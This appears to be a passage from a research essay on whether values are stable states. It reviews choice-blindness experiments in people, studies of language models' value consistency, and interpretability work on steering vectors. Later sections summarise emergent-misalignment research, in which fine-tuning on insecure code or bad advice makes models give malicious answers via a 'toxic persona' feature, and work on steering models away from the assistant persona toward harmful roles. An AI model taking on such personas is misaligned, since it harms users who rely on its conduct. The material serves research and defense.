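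The survey used a conjuring trick to reverse some of the participants' answers. Some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When a participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and uncovered statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed where they were, but "forbidden" had become "permitted". The experimenter then asked the participant to read out and explain three answers from that page, two of them now reversed. To avoid misunderstanding, he first repeated the position in a question, such as "so you do agree that…?"

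Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and many then gave good arguments for it. Fifty-three percent argued for the opposite of their own view at least once, according to the unanimous verdict of three raters who judged the transcripts without knowing the original answers. The trick moved the answers participants accepted by an average of 4.4 points, and nearly a third of reversals went unnoticed even when the original answer was an extreme 1 or 9. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals than the rest, though politically active people were better at noticing them on current issues.

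A simple state account predicts that this shouldn't happen. If a stored conviction about surveillance produced the participant's first answer, and she consulted it again a few minutes later, she should have noticed that something was wrong. The state theorist can reply, with Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, that storing a belief is different from accessing it. That may be true, but if people fail to access a conviction when asked about it directly, the conviction explains less of what they say than one might have hoped.

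The result is worse for the view that a value is a pattern in verdicts alone. That view seems to imply that these people's values changed while they turned a page. Schwitzgebel can reply that one survey answer is a tiny part of a profile. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that attitudes people can reverse so easily aren't real, because half the Swedish population would then have no attitudes on the leading moral issues of the day.

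Leibo and colleagues' theory of pattern completion best explains the experiment. In this theory, the marked page is part of the situation, and the participant says what someone who had marked it that way would say. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) proposes a similar inference, in which people who see what appear to be their own answers conclude that these must be their true attitudes, since the alternative is that they made several large mistakes. Participants corrected only 12% of the changes when the researchers used a magic trick on paper. In a second experiment, which used a less magical procedure that was easier to suspect of malfunctioning, participants corrected 41%. The experiments differed in other ways too, but it would make sense for people to doubt the survey more when they can easily imagine a fault in it.

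The participants may also have been right about their attitudes at the time, if those attitudes had changed without their noticing. Some experiments have found that people's preferences shift toward the choice they falsely believe they made. *I once was blind* (McKay, Hall and colleagues, 2025) used the method in three studies to manipulate religious beliefs and attitudes. A lasting shift could mean that a stored state has changed or that the person has acquired new tendencies, so it wouldn't decide between the two accounts.

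*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) argues that people do detect the switch but hesitate to mention it, perhaps for social reasons. Participants' pupils widened whenever the experimenters had switched the outcome, whether or not the participants reported it, and the choice blindness effect depended strongly on details of the design. If people also detect switches in moral surveys, some of the people in the park may have known that something was wrong and gone along with it out of politeness. A state theorist could take the widened pupils as a sign that the original attitude was still there, but the widening may mean only that participants remembered their first choice, which they could do without caring about what they chose.

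## How consistent language models' value judgments are

Suppose a company wants to know whether a language model values honesty. Its testers show the model Marta's six situations and ask for a verdict on each. They then ask again with slightly different wording, and some of the verdicts change. Whether this is evidence that the model doesn't value honesty depends on why the verdicts changed.

### Three kinds of variation

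Language models usually choose each word at random, weighted by the probabilities they compute, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero a model nearly always gives its most probable answer. A verdict can also change because someone has reworded the question without changing its meaning, for example by listing "unacceptable" before "acceptable". Or it can change because the situation is different, as Marta's verdict does between the haircut and the tax form.

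If a model's judgments vary between runs or under irrelevant rewording, that is evidence against its having a value. We would likewise doubt that a woman had a settled view of a lie if she approved of it on Monday and condemned it on Tuesday, with nothing having happened in between. Variation between contexts that call for different conduct is not such evidence. A model that condemned the compliment as firmly as the false tax return would be following the rule "never say anything false", which doesn't describe Marta either.

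An invented example shows how to separate the three. A model judges two lies many times, each in two wordings, and calls them acceptable with these probabilities:

| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Praising a bad haircut | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Understating income | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If we score "acceptable" as 1 and "unacceptable" as 0, the average verdict is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. It divides into three parts:

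0.25 = 0.09 (situations) + 0.01 (wordings) + 0.15 (runs)

The averages for the two situations are 0.8 and 0.2, each 0.3 away from 0.5, which gives 0.3² = 0.09. Within a situation, each wording is 0.1 away from the average, which gives 0.1² = 0.01. The rest, the average of p(1 − p) over the four cells, comes from chance alone. Testers could remove most of it by asking many times and taking the majority verdict, but they wouldn't know this if they had only counted how often the verdict changed.

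The part that comes from situations does not necessarily show good judgment. A model that accepted the false tax return and condemned the compliment would produce the same 0.09. Testers therefore need some idea of what the value requires in each situation, and must also decide which wording changes are irrelevant.

Two 2024 studies that shaped later work reached different conclusions. Paul Röttger and colleagues gave language models a political quiz and found that the answers depended on how the researchers forced the models to pick an option, and often changed when the models could answer freely. Jared Moore, Tanvi Deshpande and Diyi Yang asked models about values in several paraphrases, languages and formats, and found large models fairly consistent, though less so on contested topics such as euthanasia. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but the disagreement has continued.

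### Forced choices between outcomes

The best-known evidence for consistency comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), they tested 23 models available by February 2025, including GPT-4o. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which outcome it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as answers. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers to estimate how likely the model was to choose one outcome over the other.

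The researchers then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, so that no ranking fits its choices. The three choices have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a model that answered at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time.

They also gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, chosen to fit the model's answers as closely as possible:

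P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the model chooses each half the time. If the difference equals the square root in the formula, it chooses the better one about 84% of the time. These utilities predicted choices the researchers had left out of the fitting, more accurately for larger models. In those models, the utility of a gamble was also close to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

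Their results do rule out random choice by the large models. But pooling the two orders removes any variation caused by order before anyone measures it. If a model always picks whichever outcome comes first, the pooled figure for that pair is 50%, and the model looks indifferent. Pooling makes sense for measuring which way the model leans on average, but as with Epstein's averages of human behavior, an average can be orderly when the single answers are not. Random sets of three from such a varied list also presumably include many outcomes that are far apart in value, and it's easy to be consistent about those.

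### Survey questions and cover letters

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell reported much less consistency in *Randomness, Not Representation* (March 2025). They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all from 2024 or early 2025. In most of their experiments they set the temperature to zero, so random variation between runs should have had little effect.

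In one experiment, researchers asked language models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. Every model's answers shifted significantly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries.

Shifts of this size are a serious problem for anyone who wants to say which country a model's opinions resemble, the practice Khan and colleagues set out to examine. The shifts don't show that models are less steady than people, because the researchers didn't also reverse the options for human participants and measure how far their answers moved. In the Swedish survey experiment, most participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, which suggests that people may not do very well on such tests.

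Another experiment tested the models' values indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated their preferences between the versions. Each of six cultural dimensions had 100 pairs of letters. The researchers then varied the task in four ways and tested whether the ratings shifted more than chance would explain (p < 0.01).

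| Change to the task | Dimensions with a significant shift, out of six | Is the change irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each separately | 3 | Probably |
| A rating scale with 4, 5 or 6 points | 4 | Yes |
| Answering as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach | 3 | Arguably not |
| Giving reasons before the rating | 3 | Arguably not |

Changing the number of points on the scale affected the most dimensions, but the effects were small, between 0.03 and 0.09 on the researchers' measure. Asking for reasons had the largest effects, up to 0.77. This change is the hardest to classify because it doesn't alter the letters or the job, but someone who has to explain a rating may notice things she would otherwise have missed. If Marta changed her mind about a reference after thinking it over, we wouldn't say that she had no values.

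Khan and colleagues chose the three roles because they thought none of them should affect how good a letter seems. That is debatable, because a hiring manager has reason to worry about whether a new employee will stay, and an applicant may care more about sounding ambitious. The roles made a significant difference on three dimensions, including long-term versus short-term orientation. Leibo and colleagues count a person's role as part of the context, so a value may allow some of this variation.

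The researchers also asked the models to answer as people from particular countries would. Even with prompts tuned for the purpose, the models' answers were on average 1.94 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from each other. With a simpler prompt, the figure was 6.14. The models were bad at portraying other people, but this is weak evidence about their own values, because Marta could value honesty and still be bad at answering as a typical Norwegian would.

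### What a neutral option changes

Both groups asked GPT-4o about the lives of people from different countries, and the format of the question explains much of why they disagree. In one of their most widely quoted results, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They first estimated the utility of saving N people from a country as

U(N) = a ln N + b

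with separate values of a and b for each country. They then worked out how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. If a is the same for two countries, this ratio is

N₁ / N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁) / a)

which comes to ten when b₂ − b₁ is about 2.3 times a. So a high ratio can mean that the model strongly favors one country. But a measures how much the model responds to the number of lives, and if it hardly responds at all, even a slight preference between countries will produce an enormous ratio. A model that barely distinguished between saving 10 people and saving 100 would seem willing to sacrifice a great many people for one.

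Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the same countries in two formats. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favored some countries over others, much as in the earlier study. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. They averaged ratings instead of fitting utility curves, so they didn't recalculate the exchange rates, but they did reproduce the finding that GPT-4o ranks countries when it has no neutral option.

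A forced choice shows which way the model leans, however slightly, while a scale with a neutral option shows whether it leans far enough to reject that option. If we ask Marta whether she would rather save a stranger from Peru or one from Norway, she will say it makes no difference. If we forbid that answer, she may pick the Norwegian every time because she once enjoyed a holiday in Norway. Her choices would be perfectly consistent, but it would be strange to conclude that she values Norwegian lives more.

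Mazeika and colleagues fairly reply that a model may deny favoring any country when asked outright, while its choices as a whole show that it does. "No preference" could be the polite answer that developers trained it to give. People's behavior can also differ from their stated opinions. Colm, the math teacher, sincerely believes that girls and boys are equally able but gives the hardest problems to boys. On Schwitzgebel's account he is a mixed case, and one could say the same about GPT-4o. Researchers could check whether its forced choices predict its behavior in other tasks, for example by having it divide medical supplies between hospitals in two countries and seeing whether it favors the country it ranked higher.

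The two papers therefore contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Mazeika and colleagues kept the format fixed, averaged over the order of the options, and found that the averages formed a ranking. Khan and colleagues found that the answers changed when they changed the format. Both findings could easily be true of GPT-4o, and Khan and colleagues accept that models may be coherent in narrow circumstances. But if a model values lives in one country more than in another, that preference should appear in more than one format, so the forced choices alone don't establish it.

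### Short answers and long ones

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) studied whether models favor the same values in long answers as in short ones, such as a single letter, which people seldom ask an assistant for. The models came from five families (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen2 and OLMo) and were fairly small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Nair and Wang tested each model before and after alignment, the further training that makes a model follow instructions and answer in ways people approve of.

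For the short answers, a model chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma must decide whether to tell people about her health. The dataset links telling them to honesty, courage and love, among other values, and keeping quiet to privacy and independence. The researchers then scored the values with an algorithm designed for ranking players in team games. It treats the values behind each action as a team, and raises the winners' scores more when the win is surprising.

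In the researchers' worked example, honesty starts with a score of 25. When its team of five values beats a team of two, its score rises only to 25.013, because the algorithm adds up the members' strengths and predicts that the larger team will win. When honesty, courage and integrity then beat a team of four that includes compassion, honesty's score rises to 29.465. This scoring assumes that four values are normally stronger than three. But a person may tell her friends about an illness for one reason, however many other values someone could list in favor of telling them.

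For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about a dilemma in order of importance, starting with the most important. GPT-4o assigned values to the arguments, and a value scored higher the earlier it appeared. These scores correlated weakly with the scores from short answers in every model family, and alignment improved the correlation only modestly.

The two scores differ in more than answer length, however, because one comes from a model's decisions and the other from the order in which it lists considerations. A thoughtful person might begin with the case for Emma's privacy and still decide that she should tell people. Comparing long answers with each other is a fairer test, since asking for 20 arguments instead of 10 gives a model no reason to express different values. Scores from 10 and 20 arguments agreed more closely than the first two scores did, especially on everyday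 dilemmas, but scores from 5 arguments agreed less well with either.

Nair and Wang also measured variation between runs. They generated ten long answers to each question at a high temperature of 0.9 and compared the resulting rankings of values. The rankings were more consistent after alignment, and more consistent for everyday dilemmas than for questions about public issues such as crime and technology. OLMo's rankings varied so much between runs that they were unlikely to correlate well with any other ranking, which the researchers suggest may explain why they matched the model's short answers poorly. The other models' weak correlations are harder to explain this way, but the study included no model with more than 10 billion parameters, and Mazeika and colleagues found that consistency increased with size.

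### What models say and what they choose

A model could be consistent in everything it says about honesty and still act dishonestly. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Hua Shen, Nicholas Clark and Tanushree Mitra asked models available by early 2025 how far they agreed with various values, then had them choose between actions that expressed those values and actions that went against them. The models' choices often didn't match their stated agreement.

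Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a certain museum, and checked whether each answer was the option with the highest utility in the model's forced choices. For the largest models, it was more than 60% of the time, which is far better than guessing if a question has many possible answers. In the remaining cases, the models named a different option, although it may sometimes have had almost as high a utility.

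In all these experiments, the "action" is only a sentence about what to do. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came closer to ordinary use in *Values in the Wild* (2025). They collected a large sample of real conversations from early 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, removed personal information, and used a Claude model to label the values in the responses. Claude often expressed practical values such as helpfulness and clarity, whatever the subject, but other values depended on the task. It tended to mention healthy boundaries when people asked for relationship advice, and accuracy when they asked about disputed historical events.

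Most of this variation between contexts looks like the kind we would hope for. A good friend also talks about boundaries more when someone describes a controlling boyfriend than when someone asks about the Congress of Vienna. But people bring different problems to Claude, and the researchers didn't give it the same problem in several wordings, so we can learn little from the study about variation that would count against a value. Claude also often echoed values the user had just expressed. If it praised frankness to someone who had said she hated flattery, we can't tell from that conversation what it would have said to someone who enjoyed flattery.

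### Guessing emoji

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) offers the largest body of evidence so far. It begins with an odd experiment, in which the researchers removed the emoji from tweets and asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, which emoji belonged there. They asked about each tweet five times at a temperature of 0.2. For over half of the tweets, the five answers were not all the same, but both models were highly consistent on mathematical problems.

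The researchers treat the emoji task as a test of subjective judgment, but the correct answer is the emoji the tweet's author used. The models therefore had to predict what a stranger did, and were not asked whether it was fitting. Choosing an emoji may involve a judgment of appropriateness in a broad sense, since a laughing face doesn't belong under a death notice. But failing to guess whether a stranger typed a red heart or a purple one doesn't show that someone lacks a value.

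Many of the inconsistent answers may come from near-ties. At a temperature of 0.2, a model raises the probability of each option to the fifth power and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose two emoji are the only serious candidates for a tweet and one is 1.2 times as likely as the other. The model picks the likelier one about 71% of the time, and five runs will not all agree in about 81% of such cases. If one is twice as likely as the other, that figure falls to about 14%. A mathematical problem normally has one answer that is much more probable than the rest, so we would expect models to answer consistently even if they had no values.

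Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often repeated the same wrong emoji. They subtracted how often a model was right from how often it gave its most common answer, which left a gap of 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3. They take this as a sign that something stable inside the models resists correction. But a man who always guesses "red heart" because it is the most popular emoji would also show a large gap, and we would call that a guessing habit rather than a value.

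### One survey, 106 models

The rest of their evidence is more relevant to values. The researchers asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs and priorities. They set each question against 625 backgrounds, one for each combination of five levels of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. They converted the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten kinds of values and compared them with the scores of about 95,000 human respondents.

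Most models were far from the average person. The average distance for models available only through their developers' services was 0.984, compared with 0.527 between one person and another. The researchers also report that many models vary less than the people of any single country, and conclude that training has "crystallized" the models' values into a narrow core.

That comparison needs care because it sets differences between people in a country against differences between one model's answers. If Marta answered the survey 625 times, her answers would probably also vary less than those of her whole country, which would not be surprising. It would be better to compare the model with individual people who took the survey many times in different circumstances, similar to Fleeson's studies of how one person's behavior varies from hour to hour.

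The names of the values are also uncertain. Five language models decided which kinds of values each question measures, and the researchers used the majority answer. All five agreed that a question about the importance of friends measures stimulation and conformity. Schwartz's benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people one is close to, seems a much better fit. The researchers scored people's answers the same way, so the models may really differ from people, but we should be cautious about saying that a model scores high on "stimulation" in particular.

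Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed easily with the background, while those for benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) hardly changed. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, their overall sensitivity to the background fell by about 12%, though they became more sensitive to risk. If the scoring is roughly right, separate results for each kind of value are more useful than a single verdict on consistency, because a model might be steady about helping others but easily swayed about status.

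The survey also included two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their average scores were fairly close to people's, at distances of 0.608 and 0.643. But their answers were the most spread out of any in the researchers' main table, at 0.480 and 0.453, compared with 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.065 for GPT-4.1-mini. This doesn't fit well with the researchers' claim that more capable models have a tighter core of values. The openly available models, most of them small, also had a slightly lower average spread than the others.

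The wide spread in the two Claude models' answers could mean that they respond to irrelevant details, or that they pay more attention to circumstances that matter. It therefore doesn't show that their values are less stable than GPT-4.1-mini's. A person who has just lost her job might reasonably give different answers about money and security than she would in better times, and someone who ignored such a change wouldn't be more principled. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to repeat the same background several times, reword it without changing the circumstances, and see how much of the spread remained.

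## What has been found inside language models

Suppose a language model gives Marta's verdicts on all six lies, no matter how testers word the questions. The answers alone can't show whether they come from separate habits or from a single state. But researchers with full access to the model can record every number it computes, change some of them, and see what happens to its answers.

If a model values honesty in the state account's sense, researchers should be able to find a feature (a measurable quantity inside the network) that is active both when the model considers the tax form and when it considers the doctor's report. Changing the feature should shift both verdicts. If only the tax form verdict shifts, researchers have found a habit about forms. If neither shifts, the feature is at most a sign of the value. The common-cause model of a trait makes the same prediction.

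### Finding a direction and adding to it

As a model reads, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. In Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, each list has 5,120 numbers. We can treat each list as a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions and look for a direction in which the points move as the text becomes, say, more honest.

The usual way to find one is to write pairs of prompts that differ in the relevant respect and compare the activations. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, used 50 pairs for each trait. If h(x⁺) is the activation for a prompt that brings out the trait and h(x⁻) is the activation for its opposite, the direction is

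v = average of h(x⁺) − average of h(x⁻)

Averaging over many pairs should remove most of what is peculiar to a single prompt, such as its topic.

A network with only two activations shows how this works. If they average (3, 1) for honest prompts and (1, 2) for dishonest ones, then v = (2, −1). To measure how far a new activation lies in this direction, we multiply it by v, number by number, and add the results. The activation (4, 1) scores 8 − 1 = 7, while (2, 4) scores 4 − 4 = 0. To steer the model, we add a multiple of v and let the later layers continue from there:

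h′ = h + αv

With α = 0.5, the activation (2, 4) becomes (3, 3.5), which scores 2.5. A negative α moves the model the other way.

Runjin Chen and colleagues applied this method to character traits in 2025 and called the results persona vectors. The traits included evil and sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. For evil, they compared a model's activations when they instructed it to be evil with its activations when they instructed it to be kind. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait, or subtract it to suppress the trait. Character training aims at the same result, but developers train the model on chosen examples of how it should and shouldn't behave.

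*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) acknowledges that nobody knows precisely why steering works. Steering also works much better for some behaviors than for others. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering Llama 3.1 8B to show personality traits scored 90.8, while instructing it to show them scored 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and instructions scored 89.1. The researchers suggest that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't easily supply the knowledge needed to imitate a public figure.

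### One value in definitions, stories and decisions

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) came close to running the test described above. They studied ten values, including integrity, equality and curiosity, in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each value they trained a probe, a simple formula that computes a score from a model's activations. They trained each probe only on abstract passages about its value, such as explanations of curiosity, then applied it to stories and to reasoning about decisions.

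The probes worked on all three kinds of text. In one example, children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. The word "curiosity" never appears, but if a model has learned the concept, its activations should still reflect it. In all six models, the probe for a value gave higher scores to texts about that value than to texts about the other nine.

The researchers also steered the models using the probes' directions. Steering changed whether the models judged an event to be related to a value and which of two actions they chose, such as searching for treasure or going home safely. It did not change how they interpreted abstract descriptions of the value. The researchers conclude that the models have value representations that connect abstract ideas with action.

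Only the result about choices bears directly on valuing. A model that says the diary story is about curiosity has recognized a value, but a reader who doesn't care about curiosity could do the same. The researchers also left out events on which a model already had a strong opinion, so the results show that steering can decide close cases, but not that it could make a model approve of a lie it firmly rejects.

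*Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) tests more directly whether one direction affects different choices. The researchers tried to change how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct weighs conflicting values. For each pair of values, they built a steering direction from what fifteen other pairs had in common. These directions shifted the model's judged preference by an average of 42.8 points, compared with 59.0 for directions fitted to the pair itself and 3.2 for random ones. So the model doesn't seem to have a separate habit for each conflict. But a direction shared by many pairs may correspond to something more general than any one value, such as how cautious the model is.

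The directions for different values also have some of the circular structure that Schwartz found in people. *Steering Geometry* (2026) reports that this structure is stronger in larger and more recent model families. With the extraction methods that captured it best, steering toward one value also strengthened compatible values and weakened opposing ones. But the structure was weaker in models trained to follow instructions, which the researchers interpret as a conflict between that training and richer representations of values. Another possibility is that the structure mainly reflects what the models learned about people's values from text, in which case it is weak evidence of what the assistant itself values.

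### Bad code and bad character

The best-known evidence for a common cause comes from an experiment in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. It did so in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

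We would expect a result like this if a single state lay behind many judgments. If Marta took a job that required her to falsify invoices, and soon began lying to her sister and to patients, we would suspect that the job had changed more than her habits with invoices. The version with the security course makes this explanation more plausible, because the code was the same and only its apparent purpose differed.

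In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside the model. They first showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect as training on insecure code, while good advice does not. They also got the effect by rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for bad answers. Because a reward is a score and carries far less information than an example, they suggest that the training makes use of something already in the model.

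They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a set of 2.1 million. They selected the 1,000 features that had become most active after the bad training, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They named the strongest the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the training domains they examined.

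Wang and colleagues attribute this to what models learn before fine-tuning. A model trained on a vast amount of text learns to predict many kinds of characters, some of them wicked. If a developer then rewards it for bad car advice, strengthening the kind of character who gives bad advice is an easy way to make such advice more likely, and that character also recommends robbing banks. Some of the o3-mini models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning.

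Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering could also return misaligned models almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

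Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the cause in a model before any bad training. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answer twice, once after the speaker was described as dangerously reckless and once after the speaker was described as carefully cautious. Any difference in the activations therefore had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf found a small set of directions for this difference in each of four subjects, including medicine and code. The sets overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

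Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad data while removing these directions from its activations. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without training it on bad data, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

If other models give the same result, it will be hard to explain by separate habits. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad behavior it was being trained on, so it may have avoided becoming broadly misaligned only because it never learned that narrow behavior. Nadaf also used a single model, which didn't show the contrast that Betley and colleagues had found. It gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version.

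Even if there is a common cause, it is less like a value than one might expect. Most of the ten features in GPT-4o concern sarcasm, satire or fiction, and none obviously represents harming people as good. Their effects also differ. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors. So misalignment in GPT-4o seems to have several partial causes, which bad training tends to strengthen together.

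### Does bad training spread by resemblance?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that bad behavior learned in fine-tuning spreads to prompts that resemble the training data, much as a man who learns to cheat on his tax form may soon cheat on a similar customs form. They used the original model's activations to measure how close each of 822 test prompts lay to the training data, and then fine-tuned the model. The fine-tuned model tended to give more evil answers to closer prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73.

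That figure probably overstates the relation for single prompts, because the researchers averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the best correlation. Still, there was almost no such relation before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

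A strong effect of distance counts against a cause that operates equally everywhere, but the state account doesn't require the cause to be uniform. Pope and Turner's shards have the most influence in situations like those in which they formed. A shard that formed during training on bad medical advice would affect questions about diet more than questions about poetry.

Li and colleagues found stronger evidence against a single cause by comparing misalignment directions in the open model Olmo 3.1. The directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The directions from bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Removing the medical-advice direction from the model trained on bad medical advice lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code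 direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.28%. Insecure code and bad medical advice therefore seem to have changed different things in Olmo.

The researchers also conclude that bad training doesn't give a model a general evil persona, because when a model is only instructed to be evil, its evil answers show no consistent relation to distance. The correlation averages −0.08 across such models, but it is strong in opposite directions for Olmo (−0.66) and Gemma 3 (+0.69). A persona could also affect some subjects more than others, just as a sarcastic man may be earnest about his children.

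The size of these effects depends heavily on details of the data. Li and colleagues lowered misalignment by an average of 52.5% just by changing the format of the training examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed enough to make misaligned models behave well again, but that most of this recovery depended on a difference in answer length. It also reports only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. Wang and colleagues had restored GPT-4o's behavior with just 120 examples of secure code, and it would be worth checking whether answer length played a part there too. Why narrow training generalizes so broadly is still an open question, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

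### The assistant as one character among many

If bad training works partly by strengthening a bad character, a model's usual good conduct may likewise depend on the character it usually plays. Researchers call this character a persona, to distinguish it from the trained network that produces it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester, and recorded their activations. They subtracted the average activations across the roles from the average for the model's ordinary answers, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

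Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to adopt another identity. When instructed to act as an economist, Qwen 3 32B normally still described itself as a language model, but after this steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering toward the assistant made all three models less likely to follow instructions to play a harmful character.

Models also drift along this axis in conversation without anyone steering them. They stayed close to the assistant when simulated users asked for help with code, but moved away in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. How far they moved depended mostly on the user's latest message. The farther a model was from the assistant, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question, with correlations from 0.39 to 0.52.

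The researchers reduced the drift by setting a minimum, τ, for how far the activation must lie in the assistant's direction:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1, and h·v is the activation's score in that direction. If τ is 3 and the score is 5, the formula changes nothing. If the score is 1, it adds 2v, raising the score to 3. In the two models they tested, applying the formula led to nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to attempts at corrupting the persona, without making the models worse at other tasks.

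The axis passes both parts of the test for a common cause, since it differs between many contexts and changing it affects conduct in all of them. But it measures how much the model resembles its usual character, the assistant, which combines honesty, patience and tidy prose. In Leibo and colleagues' terms, it is closer to an answer to "What kind of person am I?" than to a representation of honesty as valuable. Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models only "loosely" to the assistant. If the assistant has values, they belong to a character that the network can stop producing mid-conversation.

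### What steering can and cannot show

Steering could mislead us about what explains a model's behavior by creating a tendency the model didn't have. Three glasses of wine might make Marta tell a friend what she really thinks of his novel, but we wouldn't conclude that something like wine explains her honesty when she is sober. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that on simple questions, such as which day comes four days after Monday, adding a direction in the usual way took models far outside their natural range of behavior. *Why Steering Works* (2026) similarly attributes the damage done by strong steering to activations leaving their normal region.

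Experiments that remove a feature are less open to this objection. Subtracting the toxic persona feature should not have improved the misaligned models' behavior so reliably if the feature had been irrelevant to it. Setting a minimum, as was done for the Assistant Axis, also keeps activations within a range that the model reaches on its own. The best evidence would combine both kinds of experiment with a measurement showing that the feature already varies with the model's judgments without intervention.

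Another objection is that a direction may not be the only one with its effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath start from an approximation in which steering changes the model's output by αJv, where J is a table of how sensitive each output is to each activation. If J sends some direction v₀ to zero, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. For example, if the output depended only on the first of two activations, adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 5) would come to the same thing. In two small models, the researchers added random sideways vectors to directions for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, and found almost no difference in how strongly the answers showed the trait.

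Their measurements of the raw scores for the next word complicate this. In the smaller model, steering toward formality moved these scores by 43.7, and adding a sideways vector of the same length moved them by 40.9 from there. So the extra vector changed what the model was likely to write next, though not how formal the writing was. Venkatesh and Kurapath are right that we can't identify the direction that represents a trait from a change in behavior alone. But a state theorist doesn't need a unique direction. If many directions change a model's honesty because they share a component that affects it, that component could still be the common cause.

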